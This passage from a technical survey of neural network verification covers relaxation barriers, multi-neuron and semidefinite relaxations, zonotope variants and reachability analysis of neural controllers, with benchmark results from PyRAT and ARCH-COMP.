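Xu and colleagues ran α-CROWN inside branch and bound on a GPU and called a linear-programming solver only to check whether a subproblem was empty. Their verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic one that solved a linear program for every subproblem.

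### How much does the one-neuron barrier cost?

Even perfect slopes and ranges don't remove the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues measured how much the barrier matters by solving the triangle relaxation as tightly as possible, with linear programs for every hidden neuron as well as for the output. They also proved that the dual problem can't give a tighter bound, because even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimum as the triangle relaxation.

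They compared the results by robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies under some permitted change. An exact MILP solver with a one-hour time limit gave lower and upper bounds on the true robust error. The table covers MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | Permitted change | True robust error | Limit from the best triangle relaxation | Limit from Wong and Kolter's method |
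|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the first network, at least 27% of the images were robust, but no method that relaxes one ReLU at a time could prove it. The figure was at least 13% for the normally trained network and at least 3% for the one trained with the relaxation. The enormous extra computation recovered only part of the precision that Wong and Kolter's quick backward pass had lost.

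A second experiment estimated the largest change to an image that leaves its label intact. On ten MNIST images, the changes that the relaxations could certify were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those the PGD attack needed to alter the label, except when the network had been trained with the relaxation. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Some of that gap may come from the attack, since PGD doesn't always find the nearest counterexample.

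### Constraints on several inputs or neurons

The barrier applies when the relaxation of a ReLU depends only on its total input h. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gets past it while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by bounding the output in terms of the neuron's separate inputs. On the two-neuron network, this is enough to find the exact maximum:

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

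The first inequality holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative, and the second holds for the same reason. Adding them gives y ≤ 2. By symmetry, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x1 is also valid, and the chord loses precision because it averages this bound with the first inequality. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to select a few useful ones.

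Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several ReLUs together. For the two hidden neurons, the diamond |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2 implies

ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) ≤ 1 + x1,

which again gives y ≤ 2, where separate triangles give 3. The verifier has to know the diamond, though. If it knew only that each neuron lies in [−2, 2], the pair (2, 2) would count as possible and no joint constraint could improve on the two triangles.

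The first multi-neuron method, k-ReLU (2019), handles up to k unstable neurons of a layer at once. PRIMA (2022) makes this more scalable by approximating the joint convex regions instead of computing them exactly. In their work on multi-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues show that leaving out stable neurons can be a mistake. Their example is

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

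Only one neuron is unstable, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives an upper bound of 1.5. The tighter constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which also involves the stable neuron that carries x2, gives the exact value 1 without splitting. Hjort and Rezine showed that halving the input ranges never proves this bound.

Cutting planes tighten the relaxation more selectively. A cut is an inequality that the real network always satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. The triangle program for the two-neuron network has its maximum at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.5. The cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1 excludes that point, because the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cuts to CROWN-style bounds, and these cuts can link neurons in different layers.

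BICCOS, a later extension, derives cuts from the branching itself. Take the third neuron from the β-CROWN example, with input x1 − 0.5. Branching shows that it can't be active while h1 and h2 are both inactive. In terms of the δ variables, this becomes

δ3 ≤ δ1 + δ2.

The verifier can add this inequality to the original problem and every other subproblem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that such cuts tighten the bound at the top of the tree and shorten the branches.

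### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons through their products. They start from an exact description of a ReLU:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a·(a − h) = 0.

The last equation makes the problem hard. A semidefinite program replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means its entries could be the averages of those products over some collection of points. The ReLU equations then have to hold only on average over those points, not at each one.

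On the two-neuron network, write a1 and a2 for the ReLU outputs. Adding their two equations and completing the squares gives

(y − x1)² + (a1 − a2 − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So y can't exceed x1 + √2, which is at most 1 + √2, or just under 2.42. The semidefinite program gives the same limit and proves the network safe without a split.

The bound isn't exact because errors at different points can cancel. The program's solution is an average of two points. Each point violates the ReLU equations, but the violations average to zero. At the input (1, 1), the solution has a1 = 1.71 and a2 = 0.71, although the real values are 2 and 0. At (1, −1), the values of a1 and a2 are swapped.

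A doubly non-negative program removes some of these combinations. It adds the rule that if two quantities can't be negative, the average of their product can't be negative either. Neither a1 − h1 nor a2 − h2 can be negative, but their product averages −0.21 in the solution above, so the new rule excludes that solution. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) plot the allowed outputs for this pair of neurons and find a strictly smaller region than with the ordinary semidefinite program.

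Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small networks with random weights. On networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, its bound matched the exact bound in 95% of queries. They also varied the width of a single hidden layer and stacked several layers of four neurons. The ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew, while the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two cases. They leave open whether this holds for larger, trained networks.

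The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every neuron. Standard solvers take time proportional to the cube of that size in each iteration. To save time, the paper replaces the matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. In a scaling test, the solving time then grew roughly linearly, though it was longer than the standard solver's on the smallest networks. The standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

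The shortcut makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best, and its value is then not a valid bound on the network's output. The solver found the true optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the network's shape. A certificate can confirm that a solution is optimal, but the paper's way of finding one requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. The shortcut will therefore not scale for verification until someone finds a faster way to produce certificates.

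### What the multi-neuron theorem rules out

It would be convenient if a sufficiently tight relaxation could give exact bounds for every network. Mao and colleagues prove that this is impossible for any relaxation that handles one layer at a time, even if it computes the tightest convex region for the entire layer. Their proof uses a simple construction. For x between −1 and 1, let the first layer output

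u1 = ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1, u2 = ReLU(x).

As x increases, the point (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The path never passes through (1, 0.5), but every convex region that contains the path also contains that point. Now let the later layers compute

2T·|u1 − 1| + 2T·|u2 − 0.5|,

which two ReLUs per absolute value can do. The smallest real output is T, but at (1, 0.5) the formula gives 0. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore too low by at least T, and T can be as large as we like.

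Constraints that span several layers don't solve the problem in general. Inserting enough identity layers, which pass their values on unchanged, between the two halves of a network prevents any single constraint from linking them. Mao and colleagues show that this defeats every relaxation that covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, such as 90%. They checked all their proofs in the proof language Lean.

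The theorem shows that for any input set that is a convex polytope with more than one point, and for any error, some network has at least that error. It doesn't establish that trained networks resemble the construction, or that a relaxation will fail on a particular query. A proof of safety rarely needs exact bounds. The semidefinite bound of 2.42 is too high by more than 0.4, but it still proves that y stays below 2.6. The theorem also doesn't rule out every convex formulation. The doubly non-negative program is a relaxation of a "completely positive" program, which is convex and exact but NP-hard to solve.

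Mao and colleagues also give two ways to make layer-by-layer relaxations exact. One adds a polynomial number of ReLU neurons that leave the network's outputs on the input set unchanged. These neurons clip the output to its true range, so adding them requires already having the range that verification is meant to find. They don't present this as a practical method.

They consider it an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, but for one fixed input set, clipping helps even interval arithmetic. On the two-neuron network, replacing y with 2 − ReLU(2 − y) changes no output and narrows the interval from [0, 4] to the exact [0, 2]. The relaxations do differ when the bounds must be exact on every box at once. Baader and colleagues proved this impossible for max(x1, x2) with triangles alone, but with the joint constraints, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) achieves it.

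The other way is to partition the input set into convex pieces whose images remain convex at every layer. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is then exact on each piece. This approach never needs more pieces than branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. The comparison assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. Real verifiers stop as soon as a bound clears the threshold, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

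### When does extra tightness pay?

If a tighter bound ends every branch of the search tree k levels earlier, it reduces the total running time as long as it takes less than about 2^k times as long to compute. RefineZono took almost 1,000 times as long as DeepPoly on the 610-neuron MNIST network, so using it on every subproblem would save time only if it ended every branch about ten levels earlier.

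GPUs make it even harder for a tighter relaxation to compete with splitting. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), while linear and mixed-integer solvers run mostly on CPUs. When the input set is a box, fast bounds with splitting have performed better in measurements. β-CROWN was much faster than a verifier based on linear programs, and Wang and colleagues also found that it proved more images robust than a semidefinite verifier in about a thousandth of the time.

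The result is different when the input set is a ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the change to an image. Linear bounds enclose each layer's values in a box, and the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a layer of 400 neurons, that is 20 times as far. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the slanted ellipsoid that the first weight matrix makes out of the ball. It derives its bounds from a semidefinite relaxation, but replaces the matrix condition, which is slow to check, with a stricter one that a GPU can check quickly.

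The table shows the share of images proved robust and the mean time per image, with a limit of 150 seconds for the methods that split. The second column gives an upper bound on that share, found by an attack.

| Network | Upper limit | α-CROWN, no splitting | β-CROWN, splitting | Affine-image, no splitting | Affine-image, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 98% | 3% (2 s) | 29.5% (109 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
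| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.5% | 0% (2 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 75.5% | 5% (2 s) | 24% (105 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained to limit sensitivity | 47% | 24.5% (2 s) | 35.5% (38 s) | 45% (3 s) | 45.5% (7 s) |

A single tight bound proved more cases than two minutes of splitting with loose bounds did. Splitting still helped on top of the tight bound, by up to 17.5 percentage points, except on the last network, where almost nothing was left to prove. Cutting planes made little difference in this setting, with BICCOS proving at most 1.5 percentage points more than β-CROWN on any of the 14 networks tested. Chiu and colleagues left out GCP-CROWN because it can't generate suitable cuts for balls, so these results provide little evidence about how useful cuts are for boxes.

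A verifier can also do the heavy computation once and reuse the result. Chiu and colleagues optimise the ellipsoid's parameters for the original query, then keep them fixed in every subproblem and adjust only the parameters that take less computation to optimise. α,β-CROWN's 2021 entry also ran its mixed-integer programs before the first split. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 verifier that worked best when it applied its multi-neuron constraints before splitting.

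## What do constrained, polynomial and hybrid zonotopes add?

The relaxations in the previous section tighten the constraints around the ReLUs. A verifier can also gain precision by changing the shape it passes from layer to layer.

A plain zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and symmetric about its centre. The true output set of a ReLU layer often lacks one or both properties. In the two-neuron network, the possible pairs of hidden outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has an area of 2. A symmetric convex set that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, so any zonotope containing this triangle has an area of at least 4. The zonotope from DeepZ's formula has an area of 7.

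The zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) contains the triangle and gives the exact output range, [0, 2]. DeepZ doesn't produce this zonotope because it encloses each neuron separately, so symmetry alone doesn't explain the upper bound of 3.

Being limited to convex sets matters less at the output than in the hidden layers. If the unsafe set is a single half-space that doesn't intersect the true output set, it doesn't intersect that set's convex hull either. In a hidden layer, replacing a bent set with its convex hull can cause an arbitrarily large error later in the network, as in Mao and colleagues' example of a path that turns a corner.

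### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope has a centre, generators and factors like an ordinary zonotope, but its factors must also satisfy linear constraints. The constraints can cut off corners, so the set need not be symmetric. For example, the triangle above consists of the points (1 + e1, 1 + e2) with e1 + e2 ≤ 0. Zhang and Xu (2022) note in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* that these sets are equivalent to convex polytopes. They therefore describe the same shapes as bounded star sets.

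Zhang and Xu write the constraints as equations, whereas Lemesle and colleagues use inequalities in their verifier PyRAT. Both forms can represent the same sets, because an inequality becomes an equation when an extra factor represents its slack, and an equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities.

At an unstable ReLU with input h and output a, PyRAT applies DeepZ's formula and then cuts the parallelogram down to the triangle with the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h, as Debbas and colleagues do. Zhang and Xu build the triangle directly, with four new factors and three equations. One factor represents the output, and the other three are slack variables for the triangle's three inequalities.

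Both versions give the range [0, 3] on the two-neuron network, as do other methods that use a separate triangle for each neuron. A constrained zonotope could represent the hidden outputs exactly, but the ReLU step doesn't produce the constraint linking the two neurons (e3 + e4 ≤ 0 in DeepZ's factors).

As with star sets, the tightest bounds now require linear programs, but PyRAT avoids a solver by using the dual problem. Suppose an output equals c + g·e and the constraints are Ae + b ≥ 0. For any list t of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint, the output is at least

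c − t·b − ‖g − tA‖₁.

With every multiplier at 0, this bound equals the plain zonotope's, which is −1 on the two-neuron network. Setting the multipliers for the constraints ReLU(h1) ≥ 0 and ReLU(h2) ≥ 0 to 1 raises the bound to the exact value, 0. PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient steps, as β-CROWN does. Lemesle and colleagues chose this method because solvers become slow as constraints accumulate and often don't account for rounding errors.

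Constraints on the factors can also describe which inputs might produce a given output. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* trains a network whose zero outputs mark a boundary between a system's reachable and unsafe states. One safety condition applies only on this boundary, so the method needs to enclose every state where the output could be zero. It applies CORA's input refinement to regions of states, but looks for zero outputs instead of unsafe ones. Repeatedly splitting these regions leaves a union of small zonotopes around the boundary.

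### Polynomial zonotopes

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) encloses network outputs in sets that can be curved. A polynomial zonotope multiplies some of its generators by products of factors, such as α1²·α2, instead of single factors. Each factor still lies between −1 and 1. For example, the points (α, α²) form part of a parabola, which is neither convex nor symmetric about a point. The set can also have ordinary generators, each with its own independent factor.

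These sets can represent the result of applying a polynomial to a neuron's input, so the verifier can approximate an unstable ReLU with a parabola instead of a line. For ReLUs, Kochdumper and colleagues give the formula

g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)²,

written here in a shorter equivalent form. The parabola starts at (l, 0) with slope zero and ends at (u, u). The verifier then computes the largest and smallest difference between the ReLU and the parabola, and adds an independent error term that covers this range.

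Both hidden neurons in the two-neuron network have the range [−2, 2], so g(h) = (h + 2)²/8. This exceeds the ReLU by between 0 and 0.5, whereas DeepZ's error term covers a range of width 1. Adding the two parabolas gives

y = 1 + x1 + (x1² + x2²)/4 − r1 − r2,

where the errors r1 and r2 lie between 0 and 0.5. The largest value is 2.5, at the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The threshold is 2.6, so this proves the network safe without a split or a solver.

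The squares keep part of the dependence between the neurons. h1² and h2² can each reach 4, but their sum, 2·x1² + 2·x2², never exceeds 4 either. The convex relaxation barrier doesn't apply because the region around each parabola isn't convex.

Finding the exact range of a large polynomial zonotope would take too long. Kochdumper and colleagues instead treat each product as independent, with values from 0 to 1 if all its exponents are even and from −1 to 1 otherwise. On the two-neuron network, this gives [−1, 2.5], while the enclosure's exact range is [−0.75, 2.5]. The lower bound is too low because the method lets x1 be −1 while x1² is 0.

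A parabola can be less accurate than a line. The formula becomes less accurate when one end of the input range is much further from zero than the other. On [−0.4, 2], for example, the parabola's error range is 0.38 wide, compared with 0.33 for DeepZ's line.

The number of generators also grows quickly. Squaring a sum of h terms produces up to h(h + 1)/2 squares and products, so 100 generators can become 5,150 after one layer and about 13 million after two, before the verifier merges duplicates. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend order reduction for deep networks. In their ACAS Xu experiments, they used parabolas in the first two layers and lines in the other four.

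With input splitting, their method took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds on five ACAS Xu queries. It was the fastest tool on one query, but the star-set tool nnenum was faster on the other four. The method is mainly for analysing networks that control physical systems.

### Refining only some of the neurons

A verifier can limit this growth by using higher-order polynomials only where they help most. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, added such a method to CORA. It first approximates every neuron with a line and computes the output set. If that set touches the unsafe set, it raises the polynomial order for selected neurons, from a line to a parabola, then to a cubic and so on, and recomputes the output set without splitting the input set.

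To choose which neurons to refine, the method multiplies each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's outputs. It calculates the sensitivity from derivatives at a random point in the input set. The method may therefore refine a neuron with a smaller error before one with a larger error if the first has more influence on the output.

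Refining a whole layer usually worked better than refining single neurons. The highest polynomial order in a layer determines the number of generators, so raising the other neurons to the same order adds no generators.

The method also keeps the narrowest range found for each neuron in any round, because refinement can make the quick range estimate worse. For example, α1 − α1·α2² always lies between −1 and 1, but treating its two terms as independent gives [−2, 2].

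Ladner and Althoff compared six ways of choosing what to refine, on random sigmoid networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. Error times sensitivity gave the smallest output set on all ten networks with eight activation layers, but on only one of the ten with two activation layers, where the error alone gave the smallest set on five. For deep networks, the method was up to a thousand times faster than refining every neuron in each round without reusing the ranges.

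They also tested it on an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. For ten images, they increased the permitted change until lines could no longer prove robustness. Refinement still proved all ten robust, in 48 seconds on average. Because they chose the changes this way, the test shows that refinement can help, but not how often it would help on ordinary queries.

In theory, the computed output set converges to the true one as the number of rounds grows, if the verifier never reduces the number of generators. In practice, the comparison stopped at fifth-order polynomials and one million generators. Convergence is slower for ReLU than for sigmoid or tanh because polynomials are smooth and ReLU has a sharp bend.

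### Analog networks

Polynomial zonotopes are a natural choice when the uncertainty is polynomial. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks built as analog circuits, where small manufacturing differences change the weights. They modelled each weight as a cubic polynomial in two transistor parameters, plus a small error. This makes the weight matrix a polynomial zonotope, which the verifier multiplies by the set of values entering the layer. Because all the weights depend on the same two parameters, the enclosure captures how the weights vary together.

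The analysis took 1.2 to 9.5 seconds per input on four small networks, while 1,000 circuit simulations took 14 minutes to 23 hours. On average, the enclosures contained 97.8% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs. They missed some because the parameter ranges were chosen to cover about 99% of the variation. The guarantee therefore applies only to circuits within those ranges, and only if the polynomial model is accurate.

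These percentages don't measure tightness, since a huge enclosure would contain every simulation. An example with the Iris flower data set is better evidence. Polynomial zonotopes proved that the circuit always chose the correct class, but the plain zonotope was too large to prove it. Precision was still limited for wide parameter ranges. The convolutional MNIST network classified 93% of the test images correctly without variation. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could verify 64% for variation of up to two standard deviations and 28% for up to three. Some of the unverified cases may be real failures, because the circuits are sensitive to these variations.

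### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope adds binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1, to a constrained zonotope. Each combination of binary values gives one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with n binary factors is a union of up to 2^n of them. It can therefore represent both sides of a ReLU without approximation error, as Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) show in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*.

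A hybrid zonotope can represent the ReLU's graph over a range [−a, a] using three copies of one parallelogram. The lower edges of the first copy are exactly the two straight parts of the graph. The second copy touches the first only along the flat part, and the third touches it only along the sloped part. A binary factor selects the second or third copy, and the constraints keep only the points that the selected copy shares with the first.

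Each neuron adds four continuous factors, one binary factor and three constraints, including one that connects it to the previous layer. For the two-neuron network, the two binary factors represent the four combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the exact output range is [0, 2]. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs needs 1,200 continuous factors, 300 binary factors and 900 constraints, plus a few for the input set.

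This description is compact, but the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer linear program to find out whether the set contains an unsafe output. The exponential work therefore moves from computing the set to checking it.

Unlike an ordinary mixed-integer encoding, a hybrid zonotope encoding produces a set that later calculations can use. Ortiz and colleagues build the relation between a network's inputs and outputs once, then intersect it with each new input set, as long as the ranges remain large enough. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such exact output sets in training.

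Letting the binary factors take any value between −1 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation for each ReLU, as in an ordinary mixed-integer encoding. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) studies hybrid zonotopes for which this relaxation gives the smallest convex set containing the original. In an example based on a network with 20 hidden neurons, the resulting constrained zonotope has 2,047 factors and 1,792 constraints. Ortiz and colleagues' exact description of a network that size needs 80 continuous factors, 20 binary factors and 60 constraints.

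### How the shapes compare in PyRAT

Lemesle and colleagues compared plain, constrained and hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT. Their hybrid zonotopes, like those of Ortiz and colleagues, have binary factors and equations, although PyRAT's constrained zonotopes use inequalities.

The table covers 60 LinearizeNN queries, limited to 60 seconds each, and 186 ACAS Xu queries, limited to 116 seconds each. The LinearizeNN networks have four inputs and the ACAS Xu networks have five. The times are totals.

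| Method | LinearizeNN: proved / falsified | Time | ACAS Xu: proved / falsified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no splitting | 3 / 0 | 12 s | 4 / 13 | 27 s |
| Constrained, no splitting | 10 / 0 | 52 s | 42 / 13 | 137 s |
| Plain, input splitting | 58 / 2 | 123 s | 133 / 45 | 3,377 s |
| Constrained, input splitting | 58 / 2 | 192 s | 138 / 47 | 2,921 s |
| Constrained, neuron splitting | 19 / 0 | 2,521 s | 83 / 42 | 11,022 s |
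| Hybrid | 11 / 0 | 3,182 s | 22 / 14 | 18,184 s |

Without splitting, the constraints raised the number of ACAS Xu proofs from 4 to 42. Input splitting helped more. With it, even plain zonotopes settled all the LinearizeNN queries and 96% of the ACAS Xu queries. Neuron splitting was less effective than input splitting because these networks have few inputs but up to 500 unstable neurons.

A smaller test in the same paper used four properties of a network with 75 hidden neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. Constraints reduced the input splitting needed, so the number of analyses fell from 14,124 to 4,576. But each analysis took about five times as long (0.03 seconds instead of 0.006), so the total time rose from 95 to 140 seconds.

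The same thing happened on LinearizeNN, where the constrained version took 56% longer. On ACAS Xu it was 13% faster overall, which Lemesle and colleagues attribute to the queries being harder, so extra precision saved more work. The time limit also affected this result, because the plain version left eight queries undecided and the constrained version left one. If all of these ran to the limit, they account for about 930 seconds of the plain version's time and 120 seconds of the constrained version's. That difference is larger than the 455-second gap in total time, so the constrained version was not necessarily faster on the queries that both settled.

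Hybrid zonotopes were by far the fastest method on the mooring-line network, proving all four properties in 6.3 seconds. On ACAS Xu, they left 150 queries undecided and proved fewer properties than a single pass with constrained zonotopes. The mixed-integer programs were too large to solve within the time limit.

On image classifiers, the constraints helped most when combined with neuron splitting. Lemesle and colleagues tested 100 queries about a CIFAR-100 network with 2.5 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. Plain zonotopes proved none, constrained zonotopes proved 8, and constrained zonotopes with neuron splitting proved 32. Input splitting added no proofs, and hybrid zonotopes timed out on every query.

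## What happens when the network controls a system over many steps?

A network that steers a car or a drone runs many times a second, and each of its outputs affects the input it receives next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe such a closed loop with the equation

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Here x is the state of the physical system, or plant (its positions, angles and speeds, for example), ẋ is the state's rate of change, and u is the control that the network computes from the state. The network usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading (known as sample-and-hold).

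The verifier repeats three steps for every control period:

1. Pass the set of possible states through the network to get a set of possible controls.
2. Pass the states and controls through the plant's equations to enclose every state the system can reach during the period.
3. Use the set at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), for example, bounds the controller with CROWN and the plant with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that covers their error.

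The system avoids the unsafe states if none of the enclosures touches them. Some properties require the system to reach a goal, and the verifier proves these by showing that an enclosure lies entirely inside the goal. A loose enclosure can prevent either proof by touching an unsafe state or extending outside the goal.

### Losing the link between state and control

Suppose the two-neuron network controls x1 while x2 stays constant:

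next x1 = x1 − y/2, next x2 = x2.

Both start anywhere in [−1, 1]. After the first step, the true range of x1 is [−1, 0], and it stays there forever.

The exact range of the control y is [0, 2]. If a verifier treats this range and the range of x1 as unrelated, it gets a lower bound of −1 − 1 = −2 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The lower bound combines x1 = −1 with y = 2, but the network always outputs 0 when x1 is −1. The same mistake reduces the lower bound by another 1 at every later step.

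A zonotope keeps the link because the state and the control share factors. Substituting y = 1 + x1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 gives

next x1 = −0.5 + 0.5·x1 − 0.25·e3 − 0.25·e4,

which lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. Half of x1 has cancelled.

| Range of x1 | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] |
| Zonotope with shared factors | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−1.88, 0.31] | [−3.75, 0.04] |
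| Exact control range, link lost | [−2, 1] | [−3, 1] | [−11, 1] |

If states with x1 ≤ −1.8 were unsafe, the method that loses the link would fail at the first step and the zonotope at the second, although the system is safe. The zonotope still drifts because each pass through the network adds new ReLU errors to the old ones.

Zhang and Xu keep the link in the same way for constrained zonotopes. If the plant is linear, with next state Ax + Bu, they write the control set in terms of the state's generators G plus new ones. The generators of the next state set are then

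A·[G 0] + B·Ĝ,

where Ĝ holds the generators of the control set and the zeros fill the columns for the new factors. They tested this for five steps on a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose acceleration the network controls. Their approximate method took 0.32 seconds, and its final enclosure was 80% larger than the exact set. A method based on linear bounds took 0.03 seconds, but the excess was 330 times the size of the exact set. Splitting the initial set reduced that to 19 times, in 0.89 seconds. With the unsafe region they chose, only their own methods proved the system safe. The methods also relax the network differently, so the link between state and control may not account for the whole gap.

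This link is easy to lose when one tool analyses the network and another analyses the plant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) avoids this by giving each source of uncertainty a symbol that both parts of the calculation share, which preserves linear dependencies. *BernBRS* (2026) instead merges the controller and the plant into one network, with extra neurons that copy the state through the controller's layers for use in the plant's equations. The merge is exact if the plant is affine at each step.

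### The wrapping effect

A verifier also loses precision if it replaces each state set with an upright box. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 10 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is about 16% wider than the square. At the next step, the verifier rotates this box and encloses it in a larger one. After 36 steps the real states are back where they started, but the box is about 200 times as wide as the original square.

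This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it can happen even when the network's bounds and the plant's equations are exact. A zonotope can represent a rotated square exactly, so a pure rotation adds no error until order reduction replaces some of the generators with a box.

### Safe systems that the tools could not prove safe

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying physical systems, includes a category for neural network controllers. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware for all of them. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

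Three of the tools analysed sampled controllers: CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes; CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN-style bounds with Taylor models; and JuliaReach, which combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The table shows their results on five tasks. Where a tool divided the starting states evenly, the table also gives the number of initial subsets.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
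|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown (5.6 s) | Verified, 225 subsets (67 s) | Verified, 72 subsets (825 s) |
| Quadrotor | Verified (33 s) | Verified, 1,024 subsets (3,466 s) | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown (95 s) | No result | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | Verified with recursive splitting (412 s) | Verified, 640 subsets (135 s) | Not verified |
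| Navigation, controller trained with sets | Verified (2.3 s) | Verified, 25 subsets (22 s) | Verified (7.6 s) |

The double pendulum has two links, and the network applies a torque to each every 0.05 seconds. Both angles and both angular velocities must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that they do, so CORA's *unknown* result came from imprecision, not a real violation. More splitting might have resolved it, since CORA stopped after less than a tenth of CROWN-Reach's time.

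The controller labelled "more robust" had a stricter limit of 1.5, which it actually violates. All three tools found a violation, and JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both started with every angle and velocity at 1.3. Confirming a violation takes more care here than for a network alone, because a simulation only approximates the plant's differential equation. CORA and JuliaReach therefore computed a small enclosure around the violating trajectory.

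CORA was the most precise tool on the quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables whose altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control periods. CORA proved that the drone meets this requirement about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach did. JuliaReach could not prove it, although its simulations looked correct, until each initial range was reduced to a hundredth of its original width. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach was more precise on every benchmark, so an *unknown* from one tool is a good reason to try another.

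No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. CORA's simulations stayed stable, but its computed reachable set grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, but the limit can't fully explain the failure because it does not affect how CORA propagates the set. JuliaReach also proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities, so it could handle the limit when the set was small enough. The spacecraft's dynamics are linear, so the controller's relaxation is a more likely source of the growth. It is still unknown whether the full benchmark is safe.

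Frequent control steps cause similar problems. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its output every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA's table marks the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk because the proof covers only initial ranges 40% as wide as the original ones. These ranges make up less than 3% of the original four-dimensional volume.

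### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and the same task: a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. CORA proved both controllers correct but took 181 times as long on the standard one. CROWN-Reach took six times as long on the standard controller, and JuliaReach could verify only the other one. Most of the difficulty therefore came from how the network had learned the task.

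The easier controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* turns each training input into a small zonotope and uses a loss with two parts. One part moves the centre of the output zonotope towards the correct answer, as in ordinary training. The other shrinks the output zonotope, so that nearby inputs get similar outputs and the computed enclosure stays small. Computing a zonotope's volume takes too long, so the method uses the same measure of size as CORA's splitting score.

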